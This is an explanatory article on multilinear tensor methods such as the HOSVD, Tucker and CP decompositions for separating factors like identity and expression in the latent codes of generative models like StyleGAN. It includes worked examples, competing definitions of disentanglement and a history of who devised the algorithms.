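# Multilinear tensor factorisation for disentangling latent factors in generative models

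## What a latent direction is and what disentangled means

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Many of these programs produce each face from a list of numbers called the latent code, and a different code gives a different face. The properties in which the faces differ, such as identity, expression, pose and age, are called factors of variation. Ordinary training does not require each factor to have its own part of the code. Multilinear tensor factorisation is a family of methods for separating the factors after training. These methods arrange many codes in an array with one axis per factor, then split the array so that each factor has its own parameters. Researchers have defined separation in several ways, and whether the split succeeds depends on the definition.

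### Codes, generators and latent spaces

The generator G is the part of the model that turns a latent code z into an output G(z). Three kinds of model are common in this literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder that turns examples into codes and a decoder that turns codes back into examples, with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a distribution fixed in advance. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, often guided by a text prompt.

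Much of the work on latent directions in faces uses StyleGAN, a GAN that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN has more than one latent space, each being the set of codes that a given part of the model can take. A code z in the space Z is 512 numbers sampled from a normal distribution. An eight-layer mapping network turns z into another 512 numbers, w, in a space called W. An 18-layer synthesis network then draws the image, and every layer receives w. If each layer may instead receive its own version of w, the code grows to 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, and the space of these longer codes is called W+. According to Haas, Graßhof and Brandt (2022), in *Tensor-based Emotion Editing in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, the early layers control pose and face shape, the middle layers control hair style and whether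 the eyes and mouth are open, and the late layers control texture.

The mapping from Z to W is meant to make the factors less entangled. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Codes in Z fill a round cloud without gaps, and every code must give a plausible image, so the map from codes to images has to bend so that no code produces the missing combination. A straight line through Z may then change several factors at once. W has no prescribed shape, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending, and each factor can vary along a straighter line. Karras and colleagues offered this partly as a conjecture about what training would favour, though W did score as less entangled than the latent space of a traditional generator on two measures they designed.

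A photograph of a real person has no code. Inversion is the search for a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph, either by adjusting a trial code until the output matches, by using an encoder trained for the purpose, or by doing both in turn. *Delving StyleGAN Inversion for Image Editing* (2022) summarises earlier findings that codes in W are easy to edit but reproduce the photograph poorly, whereas codes in W+ reproduce it better but are harder to edit. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) reports that most StyleGAN editing used W+. Any errors from inversion carry over into a tensor built from the codes of real photographs.

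### Moving along a latent direction

A latent direction is a vector n that changes one property of the output when added to a code w. The edited image is G(w + αn), where the size of α sets how far the code moves and its sign sets which way.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found such vectors with a method that others have since reused and adapted. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes and used a classifier to score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring codes and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary. The boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme cases and 75% to 90% of the whole sample, which includes many ambiguous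 faces.

They assume that an attribute's score is linear in the code z and equals λnᵀz, where n is the attribute's unit direction and λ is a positive constant. Moving the code a distance α along n then raises the score by λα. If another attribute has unit direction m and constant μ, the same edit changes its score by μα(mᵀn). Since mᵀn is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the other score stays the same only if they are perpendicular.

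As a hypothetical example, suppose n is a smile direction, but increasing α also wrinkles the skin and turns the hair grey. The direction is entangled because it changes age along with expression. In the model that Shen and colleagues measured, smile and age were in fact almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. Age was more entangled with gender (cosine 0.49) and eyeglasses (0.38), and faces edited to look older tended to become male. The training photographs were a likely source, since the older people in them were more often men with glasses. The follow-up, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), reports that smile and gender were uncorrelated in one collection of training photographs but clearly correlated in another, which suggests that entanglement depends on the data as well as the network.

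The problem persists in newer models. Diffusion models often come with sliders, which serve the same purpose as latent directions but typically alter the network's weights instead of a latent code. *CompSlider* (2025) shows a rival method's age slider adding a hat to a man in the street, but this is weak evidence because it is a single picture chosen by the makers of a competing method. *VIBE* (2026) gives better evidence because the problem arose in practical work. It used sliders, including one for surprise, to make training pairs for an image editor, and had to cap the change in apparent age at three years whenever the slider was supposed to control something else. This is similar to the ageing smile. Linear steps in StyleGAN's W also remain in use, for instance in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025), which cautions that codes may not correspond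 evenly to age in years.

### Three meanings of "disentangled"

"Disentangled" has no agreed definition, as Almudévar and Ortega (2024) observe in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* after reviewing the competing definitions. Much of the confusion comes from treating separate control, separate coordinates and statistical independence as the same property.

Separate control means that one can change a factor in the output while the others stay the same. Users of editing tools want this, and *SliderEdit++* (2026) measures whether moving one slider preserves the remaining attributes, which it calls disentanglement. Separate control does not require the numbers in the code to be organised in any particular way. An edit may change all 9,216 of them, and the right edit may differ from one face to the next.

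To have separate coordinates, a code must give each factor its own coordinate or its own subspace, meaning a set of directions reserved for it. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) divides this requirement into three properties. A code is modular if each coordinate carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor occupies only one or a few coordinates, and explicit if each factor's value can be read off precisely. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) allows a subspace to have several dimensions, which seems sensible for a factor like identity. However, its definition applies only where the possible changes split into independent groups. Rotations in three dimensions do not split this way, so no code can disentangle them under this definition.

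Having a direction for each factor does not guarantee separate control. Shen and colleagues tried to age faces without adding glasses by subtracting from the age direction n its overlap with the eyeglasses direction m, which gives n − (nᵀm)m. This worked in Z. In StyleGAN's W, the two directions were already almost perpendicular, so the subtraction changed almost nothing, and older faces still had glasses because the age direction the network had learned included them. In a survey of text models, *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) likewise lists factor-specific subspaces and localised control as two properties, each with its own formal condition.

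Coordinates are statistically independent if, across the whole population of codes, knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of another. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of the field's metrics, holds that factors should be statistically independent as well as conceptually distinct. Independence became linked to the other properties because they coincide in Z. Codes there come from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, so under the linear assumption above, perpendicular directions give scores that are independent of each other and respond to separate edits. In W the codes have no such distribution, and these properties no longer coincide.

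Coordinates can give separate control without being statistically independent, as an invented example shows. A program draws human figures from two numbers, a and b. Height in centimetres is 170 + 10a, and weight in kilograms is 70 + 12b. Raising a by one makes the figure 10 cm taller without changing its weight, so the two can be controlled separately. The codes could follow a population in which tall people tend to weigh more, with a and b jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The coordinates would then no longer be independent, but the two controls would work exactly as before.

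Replacing b with c = (b − 0.5a)/0.866, which has no correlation with a, restores independence. Weight then depends on both a and c, because b = 0.5a + 0.866c. Raising a by one while c stays fixed now adds 10 cm and 6 kg, so a and c are entangled even though they are independent.

Many VAEs assume that the coordinates of the code are independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated, as foot length and body height are, then under mild smoothness conditions such a model can match the distribution of the data only with an entangled code. Training it to match the data closely therefore works against separate control of the factors. Among 180 VAEs that the paper tested on pictures in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, even the model with the best disentanglement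 score mixed the two, with one coordinate following the correlation and another following the departures from it.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated factors cannot occupy independent subspaces, even when every training example has a full set of labels. The informational test for a modular code also fails when factors are correlated, as *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) points out, because a coordinate equal to one true factor still carries information about any factor correlated with it. In the example, a is height on another scale, and it still helps to predict weight.

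Almudévar and Ortega fix the test by making it conditional. Once a factor's value is known, its coordinate should give no further information about the other factors. The coordinate a passes because anyone who knows the height already knows a. This weaker condition suits real data much better, since factors there can be correlated, as when yellow bananas are common but yellow strawberries are rare.

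### A table of latent codes

The tensor methods start from a table of latent codes. For example, if three people each pose with three expressions, the table holds nine codes, each obtained by inverting one photograph.

| Person | Neutral | Smile | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | code of Anna, neutral | code of Anna, smiling | code of Anna, angry |
| Ben | code of Ben, neutral | code of Ben, smiling | code of Ben, angry |
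| Chloe | code of Chloe, neutral | code of Chloe, smiling | code of Chloe, angry |

Each cell holds a whole code, so in W+ the table is a block of 3 × 3 × 9,216 numbers. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, called modes, and a matrix is a tensor with two. A data tensor has one mode for the numbers in the code and one for each labelled factor, here person and expression. Haas and colleagues built a larger data tensor from 5,000 photographs of 100 people, who each showed six emotions at four intensities and a neutral face, from two viewpoints. Its modes are code, person, expression, intensity and head rotation. They split it with the higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which finds a basis for each mode.

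Unlike a random sample of faces, such a table pairs every person with every expression, so the two factors are uncorrelated in the table, however they correlate in the generator's training data. Only factors that have a mode get this benefit. Age has no mode here, so it remains tied to the person.

The table also lets us check whether a smile direction exists. We can subtract Anna's neutral code from her smiling one, do the same for Ben, and compare the differences. If they match, a single vector n will make either person smile; otherwise, any single vector is a compromise between different smiles.

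Researchers who work with these tables treat factors as the modes of a data tensor, which a decomposition can separate. Others hold that factors can be separated without complete labels, using tables with gaps or no table at all. Much practical editing relies on the simpler assumption that adding one vector per factor is enough. A fourth view, opposed to all of these, is that only data with known factors can settle whether a method has separated anything.

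## How a tensor decomposition is computed

A tensor decomposition of the table of Anna, Ben and Chloe gives each person and each expression a row of numbers. A core tensor combines a person's row with an expression's row to produce a latent code. The HOSVD finds the rows and the core by applying ordinary matrix methods once for each mode.

### Unfolding, products and rank

An unfolding rearranges a tensor as a matrix whose rows correspond to one chosen mode. In the person unfolding, each row contains all the entries for one person, across every expression and every number in the latent code. With three people, three expressions and 9,216 numbers per code, the person and expression unfoldings are both 3 × 27,648 matrices. The code unfolding is 9,216 × 9, and each column is one latent code.

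The mode-n product multiplies a tensor by a matrix along one mode. To compute D ×ₙ U, one unfolds D along mode n, multiplies the result from the left by U, and folds it back into a tensor. For the first mode of a three-mode tensor, the entries are

(D ×₁ U)(p, j, k) = Σᵢ u(p, i) d(i, j, k).

If the first mode indexes people and U has two rows, the product replaces the three people with two weighted combinations of them. Products along different modes give the same result in any order.

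The outer product a ∘ b ∘ c of three vectors is the tensor with entries a(i)b(j)c(k). A tensor that equals such a product has rank one. In a rank-one table of codes, the code for person i with expression j is the vector c multiplied by the number a(i)b(j). The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are linearly independent, and the multilinear rank of a tensor lists the ranks of its unfoldings, one per mode. Unlike the row and column ranks of a matrix, which are always equal, these ranks can differ from each other and from the rank of the tensor. *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) gives a 2 × 2 × 2 example with three entries equal to 1 and the rest zero. All its unfoldings have rank 2, but it takes three rank-one tensors to build it. *Some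 Mathematical Notes on Three-Mode Factor Analysis* (Tucker, 1966) shows that none of the three unfolding ranks of a three-mode tensor can exceed the product of the other two. The nine-code table therefore needs at most nine directions in code space, although each code has 9,216 numbers.

### The HOSVD step by step

The HOSVD builds on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix M as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length one), and so are those of V. The matrix Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values in decreasing order. The columns of U, called left singular vectors, form a basis for the columns of M. The first points in the direction that captures the largest share of the total sum of squares of M's columns, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

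For a data tensor D with modes person, expression and code, the steps are:

1. Unfold D along the person mode, compute the SVD of that matrix, and keep its left singular vectors as the columns of U₁.
2. Do the same for the expression mode, which gives U₂, and for the code mode, which gives U₃.
3. Multiply D along each mode by the transpose of that mode's basis: S = D ×₁ U₁ᵀ ×₂ U₂ᵀ ×₃ U₃ᵀ.

S is the core tensor. Because the bases are orthonormal, multiplying by them again undoes the third step:

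D = S ×₁ U₁ ×₂ U₂ ×₃ U₃.

A core multiplied by one matrix per mode is called a Tucker decomposition, whether or not the matrices are orthonormal. Written out for a single number in the table, it reads

d(i, j, k) = Σ s(p, q, r) u₁(i, p) u₂(j, q) u₃(k, r),

with the sum running over p, q and r. Row i of U₁ holds the parameters of person i, and row j of U₂ holds those of expression j. With the person held fixed, the code is linear in the expression's parameters, and the reverse is also true. This is the sense in which the model is multilinear.

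Fixing one index of the core gives a slice. De Lathauwer and colleagues prove that every tensor has an HOSVD and that any two slices of its core along the same mode are orthogonal, meaning the products of their matching entries sum to zero. They also prove that the slices along each mode are in decreasing order of size, and that the size of each (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals the corresponding singular value of that mode's unfolding. The general Tucker form does not fix the bases, because one can rotate a basis and undo the rotation in the core without changing D.

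### Two small tables

An invented example with two people and two expressions is small enough to check by hand. Each code has two equal coordinates, so one number per cell is enough. For example, Ben's smiling code is (6, 6).

| Person | Neutral | Smile |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |

The person unfolding has the rows (1, 3, 1, 3) and (2, 6, 2, 6). Every column is a multiple of (1, 2), so the first basis vector for the person mode is (1, 2)/√5. Similarly, the expression mode gives (1, 3)/√10 and the code mode gives (1, 1)/√2. Multiplying the tensor by these three vectors gives a core entry of 10, and all other core entries are zero. Multiplying this core entry by the parameters for Ben, the smile and the coordinate recovers Ben's smile: 10 × 2/√5 × 3/√10 × 1/√2 = 6.

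In the next table, only Ben's smile is different.

| Person | Neutral | Smile |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |

Ben's row is no longer a multiple of Anna's, so the person and expression modes each need two basis vectors. The person vectors are about (0.58, 0.82) and (0.82, −0.58), and the expression vectors are about (0.40, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.40). The code mode still needs only (1, 1)/√2. The core now has two non-zero entries: about 7.73 for the first person and expression vectors, and about 0.52 for the second pair. The signs of these entries are arbitrary, because reversing a basis vector reverses the sign of the core entries that correspond to it.

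The larger entry alone would give Anna a neutral code of 1.27 and a smiling code of 2.88, and Ben 1.81 and 4.09. Smiling would then multiply each person's neutral code by about 2.26. The true factors are 3 for Anna and 2 for Ben, and adding the smaller entry's contribution corrects both. The smaller entry therefore measures how far the table departs from the rule that a smile multiplies everyone's code by the same number. A smile here adds 2 to both people's codes, so the smaller entry is not evidence against a single added smile vector.

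The size of the second entry is also a poor guide to its importance. It accounts for under half a percent of the table's sum of squares, but without it both people's smiles would be wrong relative to their neutral faces.

### Why the core is usually full

These cores are mostly zeros because the two coordinates are equal, which makes each tensor a matrix written out twice. An SVD can make any matrix diagonal, but this is not possible for tensors in general, as De Lathauwer and colleagues show by counting. A 2 × 2 matrix contains four numbers, and it can be described by four others: one rotation angle for each of its two bases and two diagonal entries. A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor contains eight numbers, but three angles and two diagonal entries make only five, so most such tensors cannot be made diagonal by rotating their bases.

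The HOSVD requires only that the slices be orthogonal, a condition that every tensor can meet. In a worked 3 × 3 × 3 example by the same authors, 18 of the 27 core entries are non-zero, and the other nine are zero only because one unfolding has rank 2. The four largest entries are about 8.71, 3.27, 3.25 and 3.20, and all but one of the rest are below 0.4 in absolute value.

A full core lets every basis vector for people combine with every basis vector for expressions. Each factor still has its own parameters, but the effect of an expression on the code can depend on who is making it. An HOSVD of a table of faces therefore always returns separate parameters for person and expression, even if the generator entangles the two badly. Vasilescu and Terzopoulos (2002), in *Multilinear Analysis of Image Ensembles*, describe the core as governing the interaction between the modes. They use "interaction"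 loosely, since the core of the last table has a second entry even though the effects of person and smile add.

### Truncation and alternating refinement

The HOSVD reproduces the data exactly, including noise, if all basis vectors are kept. Truncating it gives a simpler model by dropping the later basis vectors of some modes and the matching slices of the core. Truncating the SVD of a matrix gives the closest approximation of the chosen rank, measured by the sum of squared errors, but truncating the HOSVD usually does not give the closest approximation for the number of basis vectors kept in each mode.

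Tucker traced the problem to the overlap between slices, since each core entry lies in one slice for every mode. Removing a slice from the expression mode therefore also removes entries from the slices for people. The person basis was fitted to the whole tensor, including the variation that was removed, so another basis may fit the remainder better.

In the 3 × 3 × 3 example, De Lathauwer and colleagues drop one slice from each of two modes, with singular values of 0.5543 and 1.0310. The resulting error is 1.0880, only 0.3% larger than the 1.0848 error of the best approximation with the same multilinear rank. Truncation generally works well when the singular values fall sharply between the last slice kept and the first one dropped.

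Even without a search for the best approximation, the squared error is never larger than the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. In the example this allows an error of up to 1.17, somewhat above the true figure because entries in both dropped slices count twice. *Multilinear Subspace Analysis of Image Ensembles* (Vasilescu and Terzopoulos, 2003) gives the same bound and a formula for the exact error, but the formula is wrong because it counts only the core entries dropped in every mode at once. In this example it would give an error of zero. The correct sum covers every entry dropped in at least one mode. The proof by De Lathauwer and colleagues contains the same mistake, though their bound still holds.

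Alternating refinement improves a truncated HOSVD by updating one basis at a time:

1. Start from the truncated bases U₁, U₂ and U₃.
2. Hold U₂ and U₃ fixed and compute D ×₂ U₂ᵀ ×₃ U₃ᵀ, which keeps only the part of the data that those two bases can express. Unfold the result along the person mode and take its leading left singular vectors as the new U₁.
3. Update U₂ in the same way, using the new U₁, and then update U₃.
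4. Repeat until the bases stop changing, then compute the core from them.

Each update finds the best basis for one mode given the others, so the error can never rise. The procedure may still stop at an approximation that no single update can improve, even though a better one exists. *Some Additional Results on Principal Components Analysis of Three-Mode Data* (ten Berge, de Leeuw and Kroonenberg, 1987) credits the method to a 1980 paper by Kroonenberg and de Leeuw.

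Truncating by mode also lets the user choose which factor loses detail. Vasilescu and Terzopoulos used 7,943-pixel photographs of 11 people under 16 kinds of lighting, and cut the lighting basis from 16 vectors to 3. Alternating refinement converged in three rounds. Shadows and highlights faded, but the faces stayed sharp because the person basis kept all its vectors.

However, the tensor model reproduced the pixels less accurately than principal component analysis (PCA) with the same number of basis images, 33. On two sample photographs, its root mean squared errors were 20.22 and 14.69, compared with 9.26 and 7.78 for PCA. Some gap is expected, because PCA chooses its basis images purely to reduce this error. PCA also uses 33 coefficients per photograph, while the tensor model uses 14. According to the paper, the tensor version looks better and has a lower "perceptual error", but the paper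 gives no values for that measure.

### The CP decomposition

The CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of R rank-one terms:

D = Σᵣ λᵣ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ.

CP stands for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, two older names for the same model. Each term has a weight λᵣ and three vectors, one each for people, expressions and the code. The vectors of one term never combine with those of another, so CP is a Tucker decomposition with a diagonal core. The counting argument does not apply to CP because the vectors need not be perpendicular and the number of terms, R, may be larger than the number of entries along any mode. For example, the tensor with three ones has only two entries along each mode but needs three terms. The first of the two small tables needs a single term with weight 10, and the second needs two.

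*Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) presents both CP and Tucker as extensions of the matrix SVD. An SVD provides both orthonormal bases and the shortest possible sum of rank-one terms. For tensors, one generally has to choose between the orthonormal bases, which the HOSVD keeps, and the shortest sum, which CP keeps.

CP is useful when each term might correspond to one mechanism behind the data, and under fairly mild conditions the data determine the terms. But it is harder to compute than the HOSVD, which needs one SVD per mode. Finding the rank of a tensor involves the whole tensor at once, and De Lathauwer and colleagues describe this as a much harder problem than finding the ranks of the unfoldings. In practice, users often choose the number of terms, R, themselves and fit that many to the data as closely as they can.

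### Ordinary PCA as a special case

PCA takes a matrix with one observation per column, usually with the mean observation subtracted, and finds the orthonormal directions that capture the most variation. These are the left singular vectors of the matrix. Multilinear PCA applies the HOSVD, often truncated, to a data tensor to find a basis for each factor as well as for the codes.

The code unfolding already has one latent code per column, so U₃ is exactly the basis that PCA would find for the same codes. Vasilescu and Terzopoulos make the connection precise by writing the HOSVD in matrix form. For the table of faces it reads

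D₍₃₎ = U₃ S₍₃₎ (U₁ ⊗ U₂)ᵀ.

Here D₍₃₎ and S₍₃₎ are the code unfoldings of the data and the core, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. U₃ holds the PCA directions, and everything to its right is the matrix of PCA coefficients, with one column per photograph. PCA treats these columns as unrelated, whereas multilinear PCA builds each one from a row for the person and a row for the expression, using the same core for every column. If the table has only one factor, say person, the tensor is a matrix, the core becomes diagonal and the formula reduces to the SVD. Ordinary PCA on flattened data is thus the special case that uses no information about how the observations are related.

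Vasilescu and Terzopoulos analysed photographs of 28 people, each taken under 60 combinations of viewpoint, lighting and expression. PCA describes each person with 60 vectors of 1,680 coefficients, one for each photograph, while multilinear PCA uses a single vector of 28 coefficients. Much of the information moves into 60 shared sets of basis images, one for each combination of conditions, so the representation is less compact than these figures suggest. Because 28 people always fit exactly into 28 dimensions, whatever the data, the method can only reveal something about faces when it uses fewer dimensions.

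Subtracting the mean can change the core, because the core depends on where zero lies. In the first small table the mean code is (3, 3). Removing it leaves −2 and 0 for Anna and −1 and 3 for Ben, and the core, which had the single entry 10, now has two entries of about 4.61 and 2.61, although the faces are the same. Tucker left the choice to the experimenter, who might keep the original measurements if they had a reasonable zero point and use deviations from a mean otherwise. Interpreting the number of entries in a core therefore requires knowing whether the mean was subtracted.

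### Who invented the algorithm

Frank Hitchcock wrote tensors as sums of products in 1927, which is the idea behind CP. Richard Harshman introduced the model as PARAFAC in 1970.

Tucker worked on psychological data, such as the scores of many people on many tests on several occasions. His Method I multiplies each unfolding by its transpose, finds the eigenvectors of the result, and computes the core by multiplying the data by the transposed bases. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ are the left singular vectors of X, so Method I is the HOSVD for three modes. In 1966, Tucker judged the 300 × 300 matrix from a study of 300 people too large to solve, so he designed another method that reduced the smaller modes first.

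De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (1994), in *Blind Source Separation by Higher-Order Singular Value Decomposition*, took the left singular vectors directly from the unfoldings and then computed the core. They wanted to recover independent signals from mixed recordings. In 2000, they published the general theory for any number of modes and credited Tucker. They described their computation as essentially a more numerically reliable version of his procedure, since it avoids multiplying the unfoldings by their transposes.

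In 2002, Vasilescu and Terzopoulos published the same two steps under the name N-mode SVD, later also called the M-mode SVD. They applied it to photographs arranged by person, viewpoint, lighting and expression, and called the result TensorFaces. They too credited Tucker with the original analysis, and singled out De Lathauwer's doctoral thesis among the later developments.

Credit for the algorithm is disputed. Tucker's Method I and the 1994 paper both make a single pass through the modes and then compute the core. This contradicts some encyclopaedia articles, which credit Vasilescu and Terzopoulos with the procedure usually called the HOSVD or Tucker decomposition and say that earlier methods depended on iteration. Repeated passes are used for a separate problem, finding the best approximation of a given multilinear rank. De Lathauwer and Vandewalle (2004), in *Dimensionality reduction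 in higher-order signal processing*, treat the single-pass decomposition and the best approximation as distinct tools. Vasilescu and Terzopoulos's contribution was to apply the method to images, with one mode for each labelled cause of variation.

The same articles also object to the name HOSVD, arguing that no tensor decomposition keeps all the properties of the matrix SVD. This objection is stronger. Vasilescu and Terzopoulos made the point in 2002, and De Lathauwer and colleagues had already listed three other ways to generalise the SVD, including CP.

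## The view that each factor is one mode of a labelled data tensor

When an algorithm finds a direction in unlabelled latent codes, someone has to look at the images and decide what the direction means. In a labelled data tensor, the photographs are sorted by person and expression before the computation begins, so the rows of one basis correspond to Anna, Ben and Chloe, and the rows of another to neutral, smile and anger. Haas, Graßhof and Brandt (2021), in *Tensor-based Subspace Factorization for StyleGAN*, count this as an advantage over unsupervised methods, whose directions do not always have a clear meaning.

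Another argument for tensors is that a core tensor allows for interactions between factors. For example, a lamp to the left of a face casts a shadow whose shape depends on the nose, so no fixed change in brightness can represent "lit from the left" for everyone. Vasilescu and Terzopoulos argue that several factors interact to form an image, and that PCA suits collections in which only one of them varies.

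### Style and content

Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, worked with two factors at a time, such as a letter and its font or a vowel and its speaker. They called one factor content and the other style. Their model gives each letter a vector x and each font a vector y, and combines the two into an image z:

z = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ.

Each wᵢⱼ is itself an image, and the model learns these images from examples. "Bilinear" means multilinear with two factors.

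If the model is right, one vector y describes a font across all its letters. A program can therefore fit y to the few letters a designer has drawn, then combine it with the known vectors of the other letters to draw the rest. Tenenbaum and Freeman reported promising results on this task, on classifying vowels from many speakers, and on showing faces under new lighting. They fitted their models with the SVD and with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model.

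### TensorFaces

Vasilescu and Terzopoulos extended the bilinear model to any number of factors. Their 2002 experiment used 1,260 photographs of 28 men from the Weizmann face database. The photographs showed each man in every combination of five viewpoints, three kinds of lighting and three expressions, with the viewpoints at fixed angles up to 34 degrees on either side. After alignment and cropping, each photograph had 7,943 pixels, so the data tensor was 28 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 7943. The last mode holds pixels because the experiment used no generator or latent codes.

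The standard method at the time applied PCA to the photographs. Its basis images, called eigenfaces, are also the columns of the pixel basis U₅ in the HOSVD. Because PCA ignores the labels, one eigenface may mix a change of lighting with a change of person.

Multiplying the core by this basis, S ×₅ U₅, gives a different set of basis images, which Vasilescu and Terzopoulos call eigenmodes. There is one eigenmode for each combination of a person vector, a viewpoint vector, a lighting vector and an expression vector:

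eigenmode(p, v, l, e) = Σᵣ s(p, v, l, e, r) × eigenface(r).

Each photograph is a weighted sum of the eigenmodes. The weight of each eigenmode is the product of four numbers, one each from the parameters for the man, the viewpoint, the lighting and the expression. Changing the lamp changes only the lighting parameters, but how much this alters each weight depends on the other three factors.

Every eigenmode is a sum of eigenfaces, so the eigenmodes can only produce images that the eigenfaces could also produce. Unlike the eigenfaces, the eigenmodes organise the variation by factor. Multiplying them by the viewpoint basis gives a separate set of basis images for each viewpoint, and multiplying them by the person basis gives a set for each man.

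The method gives each man one row in the person basis by construction, so all 45 photographs of him share one person vector. Vasilescu and Terzopoulos credit the method with the resulting zero scatter within each person, but the scatter would also be zero if the photographs had been shuffled among the men. Evidence that the rows describe people has to come from photographs outside the table.

### Recognising known people in new conditions

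In 2003, Vasilescu and Terzopoulos reported two such tests on 23 of the men. They trained the model on some viewpoints or lightings and tested whether it could recognise the same men in others. Vasilescu (2009), in *A Multilinear (Tensor) Algebraic Framework*, repeated the comparison with 75 people from a database built from 3D face scans.

| Training images | Test images | PCA | Tensor model |
|---|---|---|---|
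| 23 people, 3 viewpoints, 4 lightings | 2 viewpoints in between | 61% | 80% |
| 23 people, 5 viewpoints, 3 lightings | both side lamps on together | 27% | 88% |
| 75 people, 6 viewpoints, 6 lightings | 9 other viewpoints, 9 other lightings | 83.90% | 92.65% |

The tensor model won every comparison, but the second test, which used new lighting, suited it unusually well. Light from two lamps adds up at each pixel, provided the camera responds in proportion to brightness. An image of a face lit from both sides is then the sum of the images lit from the left and from the right, and a multilinear model can express such a sum. Turning the head moves the nose and eyes across the pixels, so images from different viewpoints don't add up this way. The tensor model led by 61 percentage points on new lighting and 19 on new viewpoints.

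A new photograph comes without labels, so recognition needs a way to find its parameters. *CausalX* (2021) notes that TensorFaces learns how the factors interact but does not specify how to estimate them from an unlabelled image. In 2009, Vasilescu solved this by multiplying the photograph by a pseudo-inverse of the eigenmodes, which gives a response tensor with one entry for each combination of basis vectors. If the photograph fits the model, the response tensor is the outer product of a person vector, a viewpoint vector and a lighting vector, and so has rank one. The procedure looks for a rank-one tensor close to the response and compares its person vector with those of the known people.

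Starting this search from a better point raised the recognition rate for the 75 people from 92.65% to 96.81%. Replacing the HOSVD with a multilinear form of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components, gave 98.14% even with the original search. Ordinary ICA reached 89.50%. *Compositional Hierarchical Tensor Factorization* (2019) acknowledges that the HOSVD version assumes each factor's parameters follow a Gaussian distribution. The multilinear ICA version also uses information that a Gaussian model ignores, which may partly explain its higher accuracy.

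These rates depend heavily on how many basis vectors the model keeps. The model that reached 96.81% had 74 vectors for people, three for viewpoints and one for lighting. With five viewpoint vectors and everything else unchanged, it recognised 0.23% of the images. The labels do not determine how many vectors to keep, so someone has to choose the number for each factor.

The separate rows can also help predict missing observations. Vasilescu recorded six people walking, climbing stairs and descending stairs, and arranged the joint angles by person and action. The model fits a person vector to a newcomer's walk, then combines it with the rows for the other two actions to predict how the newcomer would climb and descend stairs, much as the bilinear model completes a font. The prediction assumes that the newcomer moves like some weighted combination of the original six people, which is a strong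 assumption with so small a group.

### Modes as causes

Vasilescu interprets the modes as causal factors, meaning the physical, behavioural or biological processes that produce the observations. She takes the "multi" in "multilinear" to mean both "multiple" and "multiplicative". She admits that assuming multilinearity limits the data the model can describe accurately, but the model can learn from fairly sparse examples, whereas methods that allow arbitrary curves need dense ones.

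Vasilescu's causal argument depends on how researchers collect the data. To learn how a factor affects an image, they have to vary it while holding everything else constant, then do the same for each other factor. Otherwise two factors may change together, and researchers can't tell which one caused the difference. For example, if a laboratory photographed every neutral face in the morning and every smile in the afternoon, the row for "smile" would include the effect of the afternoon light. She complains that most popular image databases lack the necessary rigour.

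This is a good argument for calling viewpoint and lighting causes, because the experimenter sets them with a robot arm and a switch. It is weaker for expression, since someone who smiles on request may also raise their chin. It is weakest for identity, which no experimenter can assign and which brings age, sex and skin colour with it. The decomposition adds nothing to the argument, because an HOSVD of the morning and afternoon photographs would run just as well and return an equally plausible smile row.

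### From photographs to StyleGAN codes

Latent codes are promising data for a tensor model because a weighted sum of two StyleGAN codes usually gives a sharp face, whereas summing two photographs this way usually produces something like a double exposure. In 2021, Haas and colleagues built a tensor of latent codes from 5,000 photographs in the BU-3DFE database, which they also used for their 2022 tensor. They inverted every image into W+ and treated each emotion at each intensity as a separate expression, which makes 25 with the neutral face. The tensor was 9,216 × 100 × 25 × 2, with modes for code, person, expression and rotation.

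The inversion used an encoder and then adjusted the codes it produced. Haas and colleagues also rescaled each number in the code to have mean zero and variance one before applying the HOSVD. This gives all 9,216 numbers equal weight, regardless of how much each one changes the face.

Inversion errors can also make a mode capture more than its label describes. If inversion makes systematic errors with turned heads, the rotation mode will contain those errors along with the rotation.

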